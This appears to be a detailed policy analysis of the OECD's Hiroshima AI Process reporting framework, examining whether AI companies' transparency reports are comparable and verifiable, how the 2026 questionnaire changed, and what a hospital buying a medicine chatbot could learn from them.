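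These arguments justify giving organisations a lot of freedom in how they describe their work, but they are less persuasive as a defence of answers whose subject is unclear. Any organisation, whether a school or OpenAI, can explain its testing in its own words and still easily state which products the answer covers, whether it is writing as a developer or a deployer, and whether the practice is already in use.

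Flexibility doesn't always make reporting easier. Stakeholders told Bogen and colleagues that open-ended questions could discourage companies from reporting, because staff must spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. Small firms may find this especially hard. If readers can't tell a strong report from a vague one, careful companies also gain little reputation from doing better than their competitors. Companies with gaps in their practices may prefer to keep the reports difficult to compare.

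Bogen and colleagues recommend mixing structured and open questions, with different guidance for developers, deployers and advisers. They also want examples of good answers and more quantitative measures. They want companies to write out their answers in the report, even if that means copying them from their websites, and to explain any links briefly. Participants gave the OECD some similar suggestions, including structured response options and separate tracks for different roles.

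Some of the more specific proposals would need further work. Bogen and colleagues suggest follow-up questions, such as whether a report discusses board oversight. OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports both do. OpenAI says a board committee oversees its decisions on risk, while Microsoft says a board committee receives regular progress reports and gives guidance. A committee that oversees decisions may have considerably more influence than one that gives guidance, so the OECD would also need to ask what the committee can stop.

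Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that asking for too much detail could drive smaller companies away. They suggest a separate, lighter version of the questionnaire for organisations with limited capacity, so the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for everyone else.

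## Whether the reports can be checked

Even if two suppliers filed comparable reports, the hospital would still need to know whether to believe them. Suppose one supplier reports that pharmacists test its chatbot for wrong doses before every release. The hospital would want to know whether the supplier has this policy, whether its staff follow it, and whether the testing reduces wrong doses.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Best examples from the first cycle |
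|---|---|---|
| Does the policy exist? | The policy itself, with a date | The frontier safety frameworks that the four large developers publish |
| Do staff follow it? | Test records with dates, audits, accounts from outside testers | OpenAI's naming of METR and Apollo, which can confirm that they tested o1 |
| Does it work? | Error rates before and after, independent tests, incident counts | Microsoft's figures on how often radiologists accepted its tool's drafts |

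Most answers address only whether a policy exists, and Bogen and colleagues found them hard to verify. Outsiders can sometimes confirm that something exists, such as the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, without learning how much a company uses it.

A company can also fail to follow its own policy without knowing it. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Anthropic, which had filters against biological weapons, ran 133 million contractor chats with them off. An employee unaware of the lapse could honestly have told the OECD that Anthropic used such filters.

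### What the OECD checks

OECD staff did not check whether the answers in first-cycle reports were true. The OECD now says on its website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication, and that organisations are solely responsible for their accuracy.

Small errors can also go uncorrected. In its answer on technical standards, Google dates the same standard to 2003 in one sentence and 2023 in the next.

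To check whether a developer had tested a model as it described, OECD staff would need access to internal records and people who could interpret them. The OECD relies instead on each organisation's attestation. Its own penalty for a false answer is delisting, although national laws on false statements may also apply.

The requirement to report every 12 months is the easiest first-cycle rule for an outsider to check, because the OECD publishes the date of each report. At the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 first-cycle reporters, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had not reported within the past year. Another of the nine, TELUS Digital, belongs to the TELUS group, which did report again. The OECD still listed the nine organisations' old reports and did not mark them as overdue. It had said only that it "may" delist organisations that missed the deadline, so keeping them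 listed did not break its own rule.

### Answers that are hard to test

A reader can't test an answer without knowing whether it describes present practice or a plan. If a hospital finds no sign that a supplier does red-teaming, the supplier may have reported something untrue, or it may not have started yet. Preferred Networks' answers on red-teaming varied between plan and practice, so they would be very difficult to prove wrong. A plan with a date would be much easier to check.

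Links cause a different problem, because the linked evidence can change after a company files its report. Many of the links in Anthropic's report lead to the same page of its Transparency Hub, and at least two versions of that page exist. In an undated PDF copy, Anthropic describes "private" bug bounty programmes that cover vulnerabilities in its models. On the web page, Anthropic no longer calls the programmes private and refers to vulnerabilities in its "classifier systems", the software that screens a model's inputs and outputs.

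The change may well be harmless, since Anthropic might have opened its programmes to more people or just described them more precisely. But a researcher checking what Anthropic reported in April 2025 would first have to work out which text the answer referred to. The OECD could largely solve this by saving a dated copy of every linked page when it publishes a report.

Qualifying words can also make a claim almost impossible to contradict. OpenAI says it "typically" releases system cards for significant new models that advance the frontier of capabilities or present new risks. In the same week, it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models did beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o,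 which had a system card. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's answer, mainly because the answer lets OpenAI decide which models qualify.

Omitted exceptions can also make a report hard to check. OpenAI told the OECD that models with dangerous capabilities need sufficient safeguards before release or further development. But according to Kahn and Nolan, under the framework OpenAI published that week, the company would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. A reader who knew only the report might think such a release broke OpenAI's commitment, even though its policy allowed it.

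Companies can also change the standard. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking to build them. By 2026, according to The Next Web, it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people seeking to build such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. The rewording may reflect a better understanding of the danger, but a claim that a model is below the threshold means little unless the reader knows which version the company used.

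### Google's model cards

In its report, dated 18 April 2025, Google says that it "regularly" publishes model cards and technical reports, a claim that outsiders could already check. Nine days earlier, in the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) had reported that there was no model card or technical report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most capable model.

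The sequence below combines Fortune's coverage with an August 2025 article in TIME.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro and soon opens it to all its free users |
| 2 April | A spokesperson tells Fortune that a model card is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | A Google product director says the company will publish a card when the model leaves its experimental stage |
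| 9 April | Fortune reports that the card is still missing |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short card, 22 days after the release |
| 18 April | Google's report appears on the OECD's site |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with details of specific safety tests |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its commitments |

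A Google spokesperson told Fortune in April that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The product director, Tulsee Doshi, said Google had already run safety tests and was releasing the model in a limited way to gather feedback. But the release went to hundreds of millions of people, which does not seem limited.

The parliamentarians' letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, mainly concerned the Frontier AI Safety Commitments Google made at a Seoul summit in May 2024. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported Google's reply that it was honouring the commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked the model. Google then told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after its release. Both statements can be true, but the first would probably have led readers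 to assume that the government's testers saw the model before the public did.

The delay is consistent with Google's answer to the OECD, since a company can publish cards regularly and still publish one three weeks late. Action 3 of the G7 code, on public reporting, sets no deadline. Google has also continued to produce cards. *Model cards*, a dated list on Google DeepMind's website, includes 16 Gemini cards dated 2026.

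The OECD also asked how organisations reflect new significant releases in their public documents. Google pointed to its annual report on responsible AI, so it made no promise about when a card would appear. Anthropic said it publishes a card or an addendum with each model release. Anthropic's answer is much easier to check, because a single late card would contradict it.

Google also says that readers can find the results of red-teaming and other safety tests in its technical reports and model cards. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published two days earlier, lists human red-teaming and tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among the checks on the model, but gives no results for either. Its table of results covers only automated tests, according to the card. Google's claim about where to find results may have been accurate for older models such as Gemini 1.5, but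 it was not accurate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model most readers would have wanted to know about.

Even the automated results are hard to use. Google reports that the model's text replies broke its safety policies less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, by 3.6 percentage points, but it gives neither model's actual rate. The rate could have fallen from 4% to 0.4%, a great improvement, or from 40% to 36.4%, which would still be alarming. Google says elsewhere in the card that violation rates were low, but not how low.

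Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that the results were missing either because Google had not finished its safety tests or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to everyone. The first would mean that Google had released its best model without knowing how dangerous it was, while the second would be only a failure of disclosure. Google said it had tested the model before release, but outsiders would have needed dated test records to confirm this.

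Google answered some of the criticism in its 28 April document, where it concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google identified them to TIME only in August, as Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

The evidence needed to check a claim can also quickly become hard to find. Google DeepMind's list dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025 because it shows only the latest update, so someone checking Google's claim today could not tell from the list when the card first came out. The delay would be much harder to reconstruct if journalists had not written about it at the time.

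OpenAI had a similar delay with its Deep Research tool, which it released in February 2025. It published the tool's system card 22 days later, according to TIME. OpenAI's later report to the OECD accurately lists Deep Research among its published system cards, but the list has no dates, so readers can't detect the delay from it.

### Training data and the Stanford index

OpenAI told the OECD that its system cards include "appropriate information about the sources of our data". It says it keeps this information general to protect trade secrets.

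Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) examined the same subject in the December 2025 edition of its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives developers one point for each of a set of specific facts they disclose about their main model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI one of the 20 points for training data, for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI received no points for dataset size, language mix, the main sources of licensed data or the pay of the people who produce data for it.

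The scoring is strict. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini says that the training data included public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. The researchers who scored it decided that this did not explain clearly enough how the data was acquired. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for a more specific description, mentioning paid contractors, data-labelling services, users who had opted in, internally generated data, and a web crawler.

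Google also told the OECD that its model cards and technical reports contain information on training data. They do, but the information is thin. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google no point for data acquisition methods. The passage Google submitted, which also appears in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, describes a "large-scale, diverse collection of data" and lists text, code, images, audio and video. It describes the kinds of data Google used but doesn't properly explain how Google got them. In its report to the OECD, Google cited its participation in the Stanford index as an example of information sharing.

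OpenAI's low score does not prove that its answer was false. OpenAI claimed to give "appropriate" information, and Stanford's researchers tested for much more detail than OpenAI had promised. Some of that detail, such as the proportions of different languages or subjects, could plausibly help a competitor. A company's need to keep secret whether it pays people to write training data is less obvious. The dates also differ slightly, because OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after it filed its report. Still, a reader who took "appropriate information" to mean a reasonably full account would have been misled.

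The index's average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the indicators and added companies between editions, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies became less open.

### Safety grades and commitment scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades how well companies manage risk, which is broader than how much they disclose. For the December 2025 edition, the Institute's staff used public documents and a survey to gather evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the Institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

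Only three of the eight companies had reported to the OECD.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| Risk assessment | B | B | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Information sharing | A- | B | C |

The other five companies scored between 0.98 and 1.17. None of the eight received higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

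Anthropic received the highest grade for information sharing even though its report to the OECD consists mostly of links. This suggests that a thin report is a poor guide to how much a company publishes overall. The Institute did not set out to test the reports. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company reported under the Hiroshima process, so filing even an inaccurate report could improve a company's evidence for the index.

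The grades involve a lot of judgement. The experts could weight the indicators as they wished, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Some of the evidence came from the companies' own survey answers. The index is most useful for its criticisms, such as the finding that outside reviewers of companies' safety tests are not truly independent. The hospital could use that finding to question a supplier's claim about external testing.

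*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether companies keep their commitments. It scores 16 companies on public evidence that they kept eight commitments made to the US government from 2023 onward. One commitment was to publish reports on major new models, including their safety tests and limitations. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

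Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. But a company could guard its weights well and still score zero if it published nothing about how. OpenAI's report to the OECD describes access controls, monitoring and a dedicated insider threat team. A scorer could give it credit for that description without knowing whether the controls would prevent theft.

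None of these scores can show whether a report as a whole is true. A company could truthfully report a weak practice and get a low grade, or describe an excellent practice it doesn't follow and get a high score for disclosure. The scorers' evidence is more useful when a reader compares it with a particular answer, as with Google's claim about its red-teaming results.

### Certification and audit

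Auditors can see records that journalists and academics cannot, so they can better check whether staff follow a policy. The reports mention two main kinds of audit. One checks a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The other produces a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls on matters such as security and confidentiality.

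Google reports that Google Cloud, the Gemini app and Google Workspace have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. OpenAI reports a yearly independent security audit and says it aligns its programmes with SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In April 2025 it did not claim to meet ISO/IEC 42001, which it described as "under review for future alignment". Anthropic refers readers to its Trust Center for its certificates.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would examine whether the supplier of the hospital's chatbot has a process for assessing risks, has put someone in charge of it, keeps records, and corrects problems its reviews find. This is valuable because it goes beyond the supplier's own description. But the auditor checks a sample of the supplier's work against the standard and does not certify that the chatbot gives the right dose, since a well-documented process might still include a poor test.

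A certificate's scope also matters, since one for a cloud service may not cover how the company trained the model that runs on it. Google's certificate for the Gemini app evidently did not ensure that Google published a model card before offering Gemini 2.5 Pro to the app's users. This is consistent with the certificate, because a management standard does not set Google's publication dates.

SOC 2 is narrower in subject but can provide stronger evidence. In the more demanding version, called Type 2, the accountant tests whether controls worked over a period of months and lists any exceptions. The hospital could learn whether the supplier removed former employees' access to patient records, but almost nothing about red-teaming or capability thresholds. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, so the public sees that an audit took place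 but not what the auditor found.

To check the most important practices in the reports, an auditor would have to examine the safety decisions themselves. For a capability threshold, the auditor would need to check which tests the company ran, whether the model crossed the threshold, which safeguards were active on the day of release, and who approved the release. Testers would also have to try to get past the safeguards, because they can fail even when the paperwork is complete.

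Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the contractor chats in 2026.

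## The 2026 questionnaire and the reports made under it

The first-cycle reports may have been vague because the OECD's questions were vague, or because companies preferred not to say more. Sixteen organisations have now answered both the first questionnaire and version 2.0, so comparing their answers may show which explanation is right.

### How the OECD made version 2.0

The OECD drafted the new questionnaire using feedback on the first cycle and tested it with organisations from seven countries. The OECD says these included model developers, companies that build applications on AI models, and deployers. Microsoft says it also worked on the text through an informal OECD-led task force (Lagonsin, 2026, *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*). Companies that have filled in the form know which questions are confusing, but they also have reason to prefer questions they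 can answer without disclosing bad news.

The OECD (2026) presented version 2.0 as a streamlined form for organisations beyond large model developers, particularly small and medium-sized firms. It also promised comparable information, as it had in 2025. These aims conflict to some extent, because a five-person consultancy would like a short form, while a hospital choosing between two leading developers needs detailed answers to narrow questions.

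The OECD cut the numbered questions from 39 to 31 but added 43 lettered follow-ups, some of which organisations can skip if they answer "no". It estimated that the pilot version would take three to four hours, the same as version 1. Any time saved probably comes from ticking boxes instead of writing. Twelve of the 31 main questions take a yes, no or "not applicable" answer, compared with one in version 1, and many of the others are lists of boxes to tick.

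### Old and new questions

The table compares the two versions of the questionnaire on thresholds, testing and incidents.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Open question on defining or classifying risks (1a) | Boxes, including one for capability thresholds (1); description of thresholds for unreasonable risk, or of the policies used instead (1A) |
| Testing methods | Open questions on testing and outside expertise (1c, 1f) | Boxes, with separate ones for internal and third-party red-teaming (2) |
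| Acting on tests | Open question (2b) | Description of how the organisation decides to deploy (2A) |
| Secure testing | Open question (2c) | Boxes for 15 security measures (8) |
| Using incident reports | Yes or no (1d) | Description (2B) |
| Responding to incidents | Open question (2h) | Boxes for three practices, plus "other" (13) |
| Incident records | Open question (4d) | Yes or no (23), then a description (23A) |
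| Sharing information on incidents | Open questions (4e, 4f) | Choice of receiving, sharing or both (3), then boxes and descriptions (3A to 3D) |

The checkboxes in the 2026 questionnaire make a missing practice easier to spot. If red-teaming was missing from a supplier's 2025 report, a hospital could not tell whether the supplier did any. In a 2026 report, an empty box next to "Independent third-party red teaming" is a fairly clear sign that the supplier doesn't use outside red-teamers.

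A ticked box is harder to interpret. In a footnote, the OECD defines red-teaming as imitating an attack on "an enterprise's security posture". That fits an attempt to break into a company's network better than an attempt to get dangerous advice out of a chatbot, and a supplier could tick the box for either. The question also covers testing "both before and after deployment", so the hospital can't tell from a tick whether anyone tested the chatbot before patients used it.

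Some boxes cover a company's whole range of products. Question 15A, for example, covers what an organisation publishes about "any of your AI products", so a supplier that had published red-teaming results for its coding assistant could tick the box even if it had published nothing about its medical chatbot. Many first-cycle reports mixed company policy with details of particular products, and this wording is likely to cause the same confusion again.

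The boxes on secure testing are much more specific than the old open question, but they have a similar weakness. A company whose test environments were set up incorrectly, as some of Anthropic's were in 2026, could honestly tick the box for network isolation.

In a few places the new questions are worse. Version 1 included a question about how often an organisation reviews its security measures (part of 2g), and the answers were some of the easiest to compare. The nearest equivalent in version 2.0 is a box for "regularly" reviewing them (11A), which a company can tick without giving an interval. The list on responding to incidents after deployment (13) also lacks the asterisk that marks compulsory questions on the OECD's blank form, whereas in version 1 organisations had to answer the equivalent question in their own words.

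Question 15B should make it easier to check whether organisations do what they report. It asks how often they usually update their public documentation, and one option is "At or before major product releases". Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, which did not contradict its 2025 report. But a company that ticks this option and then publishes a card three weeks after a major release has at least departed from the practice it described.

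The OECD also turned some good practices from the first cycle into tick boxes. Question 12, for example, now includes a box for searching for similar risks or vulnerabilities elsewhere, much as Microsoft does with its companion cases. Microsoft's answer may or may not have prompted the box, but readers will be able to see from it how many other organisations report the same practice.

### Who reported

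The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post of 23 November by Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo, counts 31 reports submitted between June and September, so some may have missed that date. The post gives a new cut-off of 15 January 2027. The OECD published all 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November.

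| Group | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 16 | Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, Microsoft, MGOIT, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS |
| New in October | 15 | Artefact, Cohere, Criteo, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Felaris Global, Jus Mundi, Karavela, League, Malt, OneTreck, OpenText, RATP, Ubie, Zaion |
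| New in November | 4 | By My Side Labs, Cognisant, Odysai, SUHUL |
| First cycle only | 9 | ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital, West Lake |

Of the organizations that reported in the first cycle, 64% reported again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the nine that did not, Amazon, Milestone and ABEJA, still had a few weeks left before their yearly deadline when the OECD published the October reports, but by the end of November they had missed it too.

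Much of the growth came from France, which had no reporters in the first cycle and provided nine of the 15 new ones in October. The nine include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency, which probably helped increase French participation. Italy and the United Kingdom still had no reporters.

In May, the OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new form, but only 20 of them had a report on its list by the end of November. The other 35 included ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank, which had all reported in 2025. Anthropic and NTT reported although they were not among the named pledgers. More of the missing reports may arrive by January, since the OECD accepts them at any time.

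The reports were also slow to appear. The OECD lists the second quarter of 2026 as the reporting period for 16 of the 31 reports, so their answers were probably at least three months old when they were published. By then, a hospital choosing a chatbot could be reading about a model that the supplier had already replaced.

### Questions and findings on AI agents

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. In a hospital, for example, it could recommend a dose, order the drug and update the patient's record. The OECD did not mention agents in version 1 of its questionnaire. In version 2.0, it asks whether organisations develop or deploy them (question 14) and which controls they apply (question 14A), such as limits on the tools an agent can use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of what the agent did.

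Other boxes cover risks from several agents interacting (2), the ability to interrupt an agent or withdraw its authority (13), and telling users when a system is acting on their behalf (26). Question 14A also has a "Not currently implemented" box for organisations that have no controls yet. The question does not require organisations to describe their controls, so a supplier could tick "human oversight" if a pharmacist approves every order, or if the system has a stop button but nobody monitors it.

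OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a post of 1 December by Russo and Choi, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Some have a handful of internal research agents, while at the other extreme agents feature in thousands of product releases. Of those 26 organisations:

- 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying risks from agents;
- 16 (62%) describe how they cover agents when managing risk across a system's life;
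- 8 (31%) assess the whole system around the model, including its tools, data, memory, connections to other systems and the work it supports.

Assessing the whole system matters most for the hospital, because the same model is much more dangerous if it can order drugs than if it can only answer questions. A test of the model alone would miss that difference. Small organisations can also assess whole systems. One firm with fewer than ten employees checks which tools each AI product can access and what the product could do without a person acting.

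The falling numbers may reflect what the questionnaire prompted organisations to report, as well as how careful they are. Question 2 has a box for practices that identify agent risks, which directly prompted organisations to mention them. The OECD asked for a description of agents in lifecycle risk management only "where relevant" (7A), and it has no specific question on assessing the system around the model. Some of the other 18 organisations may assess that system without mentioning it.

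Even so, these figures improve on the OECD's 2025 analysis, which left readers to guess what "many" meant. The November post attributes the improvement to the mix of boxes and free text, which lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The OECD does not verify the answers, so the post goes too far in calling the reports evidence of how organisations put commitments into practice. For example, the 20 organisations say they have ways to identify agent risks, but nobody has checked whether those methods work.

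The agent findings are also a weak test of whether better questions produce better answers, because there are no 2025 answers on agents to compare them with. Comparing the 16 returning organisations' answers on thresholds, testing and incidents across the two cycles would be a fairer test. Comparing each cycle's overall averages could mislead, since nine organisations left and 19 joined.

### The Brookings recommendations

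Bogen and colleagues had recommended several changes in January 2026, four months before the OECD launched the new version.

The OECD recommends 21 of the 31 main questions for all three roles (model developer, application developer and deployer) and another eight for both kinds of developer. Question 18, on sources of training data, is for model developers alone. Question 26, on telling users that they are dealing with AI, is for application developers and deployers. A deployer can therefore skip nine questions, which helps, but the remaining 22 still make a long form for a small firm.

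One of those nine is question 3, on receiving and sharing reports of incidents. This seems a mistake, because a hospital is a deployer and its nurses may be the first to notice that a chatbot gives wrong doses. The labels are only recommendations, so the hospital could still answer. Organisations can also select several roles, but a company such as Microsoft that selects all three would still need to explain which role each answer describes.

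Bogen and colleagues wanted quantitative measures. The OECD added a "Tools used / Metrics used" field after most questions and linked it to its catalogue of tools and metrics. But a company can enter "attack success rate" there without giving the rate, and no question requires a test result, an incident count or a response time. Companies can also choose to report the staff time and yearly cost of compliance work, which could help the OECD judge the burden on small firms but would give the hospital no information about safety.

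**Minimum expectations.** They also suggested seven examples of what a good answer on risk might cover. Version 2.0 covers three of them well: who has authority over high-risk decisions, when in a product's life the checks take place, and whether the board oversees risk. Question 21A is particularly good because organisations must say which bodies only advise, which make decisions and which are finally accountable. Their answers would show whether a board committee can stop a launch or only give guidance.

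The OECD asks less directly about how organisations prioritise risks. It does not specifically ask whether safety teams are independent of product teams, or which measures go beyond what the law requires. An organisation can also answer the questionnaire without listing the types of harm it guards against.

Bogen and colleagues wanted readers to know whether outsiders had audited any part of a report, who the auditors were, when they did the audit and what they found. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire collects little of this information. An organisation can tick a box for third-party red-teaming, say whether a national AI safety institute took part, and name the standards it uses, but it does not have to identify an auditor or summarise any findings. The form also does not distinguish answers that an auditor has checked from those supported only by the organisation's own statements.

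Readers can browse the reports by keyword, country and reporting period. Bogen and colleagues had asked for filters by type of organisation, size and question topic. The OECD already collects each organisation's role and, optionally, its size, so adding those two filters should be fairly easy. The hospital could then find other deployers without opening 35 reports.

The OECD has opened the scheme more clearly to companies that use or supply AI rather than develop it. It is less clear whether the scheme has opened to more countries. The OECD kept a requirement in its pilot rules that organisations come from an eligible jurisdiction, and all 35 reports so far come from countries whose organisations could already take part under version 1. None comes from Indonesia, Nigeria or the United Arab Emirates, which Bogen and colleagues had listed among the excluded countries.

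The study also called for examples of good answers. The OECD added definitions and many examples of practices, but its form does not include model answers. A Japanese-language guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains the purpose of each question and what an answer should contain, so small firms that work in Japanese may get more help than those that don't.

Organisations also needed a way to separate present practice from plans. Version 2.0 lets them do this in only a couple of places, including a box for agent controls not yet in use and an optional note on whether ways of informing users are planned or being tested. It has no such option for red-teaming, which caused the confusion over Preferred Networks.

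### Risks and the measures that address them

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) welcome version 2.0's structured questions and new material on agents, but point out that organisations do not have to disclose which risks they face or which mitigation addresses which risk. A supplier could therefore complete the whole form without mentioning wrong doses. It could tick a box to say that it has a list of risks, describe who approves a launch, and name the tools it uses at each stage of development.

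The objection is largely correct. Question 1A of the OECD questionnaire comes closest to addressing it, with an optional part where organisations can give examples of contexts in which their systems could pose unreasonable risk. Question 7 covers measures in detail but sorts them by stage, from planning to monitoring, so readers have to guess what each measure is for.

Saeri and colleagues encountered the problem in a much broader study of what large companies say about AI. They sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. Mostly in early 2026, they collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find statements acknowledging any of 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and risk.

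Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 did the same, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. This estimate depends heavily on the randomly selected companies, because each one represents nine.

The researchers also compared these statements with 272 experts' ratings of the same risks. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe than less severe ones. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values.

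These results provide little evidence about version 2.0, which did not exist when the researchers collected most of the documents. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed companies. The researchers also excluded model cards, where a developer might well discuss misalignment, so the figure for that risk may be too low. A company that acknowledges a risk may still do nothing about it.

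Their finding on mitigations is more relevant. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation. The researchers had planned to match each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. Anyone who tried this with the OECD reports could easily have the same problem.

Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report against a fixed set of controls and link each control to a risk. They mention two existing lists. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to list every control in the standard and justify including or excluding it, and NIST's risk management framework has 72 subcategories of practices. Every large company would report on a small common core of risks, and the other risks it covered would depend on its sector and its role in AI.

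The written justification is the best part of this proposal for the hospital. A supplier that left out incident monitoring would have to say whether it has no system to monitor or relies on another company to do it. In version 2.0, the OECD offers a similar option only for cybersecurity, where organisations can tick a box to say that a contract makes a model or infrastructure provider responsible. Elsewhere, they can often just choose "not applicable".

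The proposal might also be less work for some companies than it seems. Microsoft has ISO/IEC 42001 certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, according to Lagonsin, so it must already have written a list of controls for those products. The company might still object to publishing the list if the details would help attackers.

A small firm would find it much harder. Matching 24 risks with 72 practices gives 1,728 possible pairs. Most would be irrelevant, but somebody would have to decide which. The OECD designed version 2.0 to attract small firms, and a full matrix would probably deter many.

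A fixed list would not guarantee comparable answers either. When two of the study's human coders labelled the same passages, on average only 48% to 64% of the labels used by either coder were used by both. Companies classifying their own risks would probably disagree at least as much. A list can also show that a control exists when it isn't working, as happened with Anthropic's filters against biological weapons.

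Saeri and colleagues are right that a link between risks and measures is missing, but the OECD could add one without adopting a full list of controls. It could ask each organisation to name its five most serious risks and, for each, the main safeguard, the evidence that it works and the products it covers. A five-person consultancy could answer that in an afternoon. The hospital would learn whether its supplier had considered wrong doses. Companies could still describe practices that no standard list includes.

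Microsoft, which helped develop version 2.0, agrees that organisations need more consistent ways to measure AI risks, but it is working on shared tests rather than a shared list of controls. Lagonsin reports that it is helping MLCommons expand a set of benchmarks called AILuminate to cover areas such as resistance to jailbreaks, performance in different languages and psychosocial risk in conversation. The hospital would learn more from a common test result than from a list of controls, but it would still need a test for drug doses.

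## Who could use the reports, and for which decisions

The reports have no official audience, so companies chose their own. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* and identified five intended audiences: international bodies, governments and regulators, business and technical partners, the general public, and the organisation's own staff. The list includes shareholders only as members of the public and omits researchers.

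Ema and colleagues propose that each organisation name its intended readers at the start of its report. A hospital could then tell when a report was written mainly for ministers, but would still lack the facts it needs.

### A hospital choosing between two suppliers

Interviewees from companies that sell to other businesses told Ema and colleagues that the reports help customers assess vendors and decide what to buy. To see how far this is true, suppose the hospital must choose between two suppliers of a model for a chatbot that answers nurses' questions about medicines. The table lists nine things the hospital must know.

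| What the hospital must know | Answer in the reports | Where to find the rest |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model gets doses wrong in this hospital's work | No | A trial, agreed in the contract |
| Known limits and unsuitable uses | Partly | System card |
| What outside testers tried and found | Partly | System card |
| What happens to patients' data | Partly | Contract |
| How nurses can report a fault | Yes | Contract, for a named contact |
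| Who can stop an unsafe release | Yes, if the supplier answers version 2.0 properly | – |
| Which version it is buying, and how much notice it will get of a change | No | System card for the version, contract for the notice |
| How soon the supplier will warn it about wrong doses elsewhere | No | Contract |
| Who is answerable if a wrong dose harms a patient | No | Contract |

The reports answer two of the nine questions, and neither answer would be enough to make the choice. A better questionnaire would provide some of the missing answers, such as what testers found, but not the one in the first row, because no developer knows in advance how its model will handle this hospital's prescriptions.

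The hospital would have to find that out in a trial, and a small trial could miss rare errors. If a model gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 200, a trial of 100 questions would have a 61% chance of finding no dangerous answers. The hospital would need about 600 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

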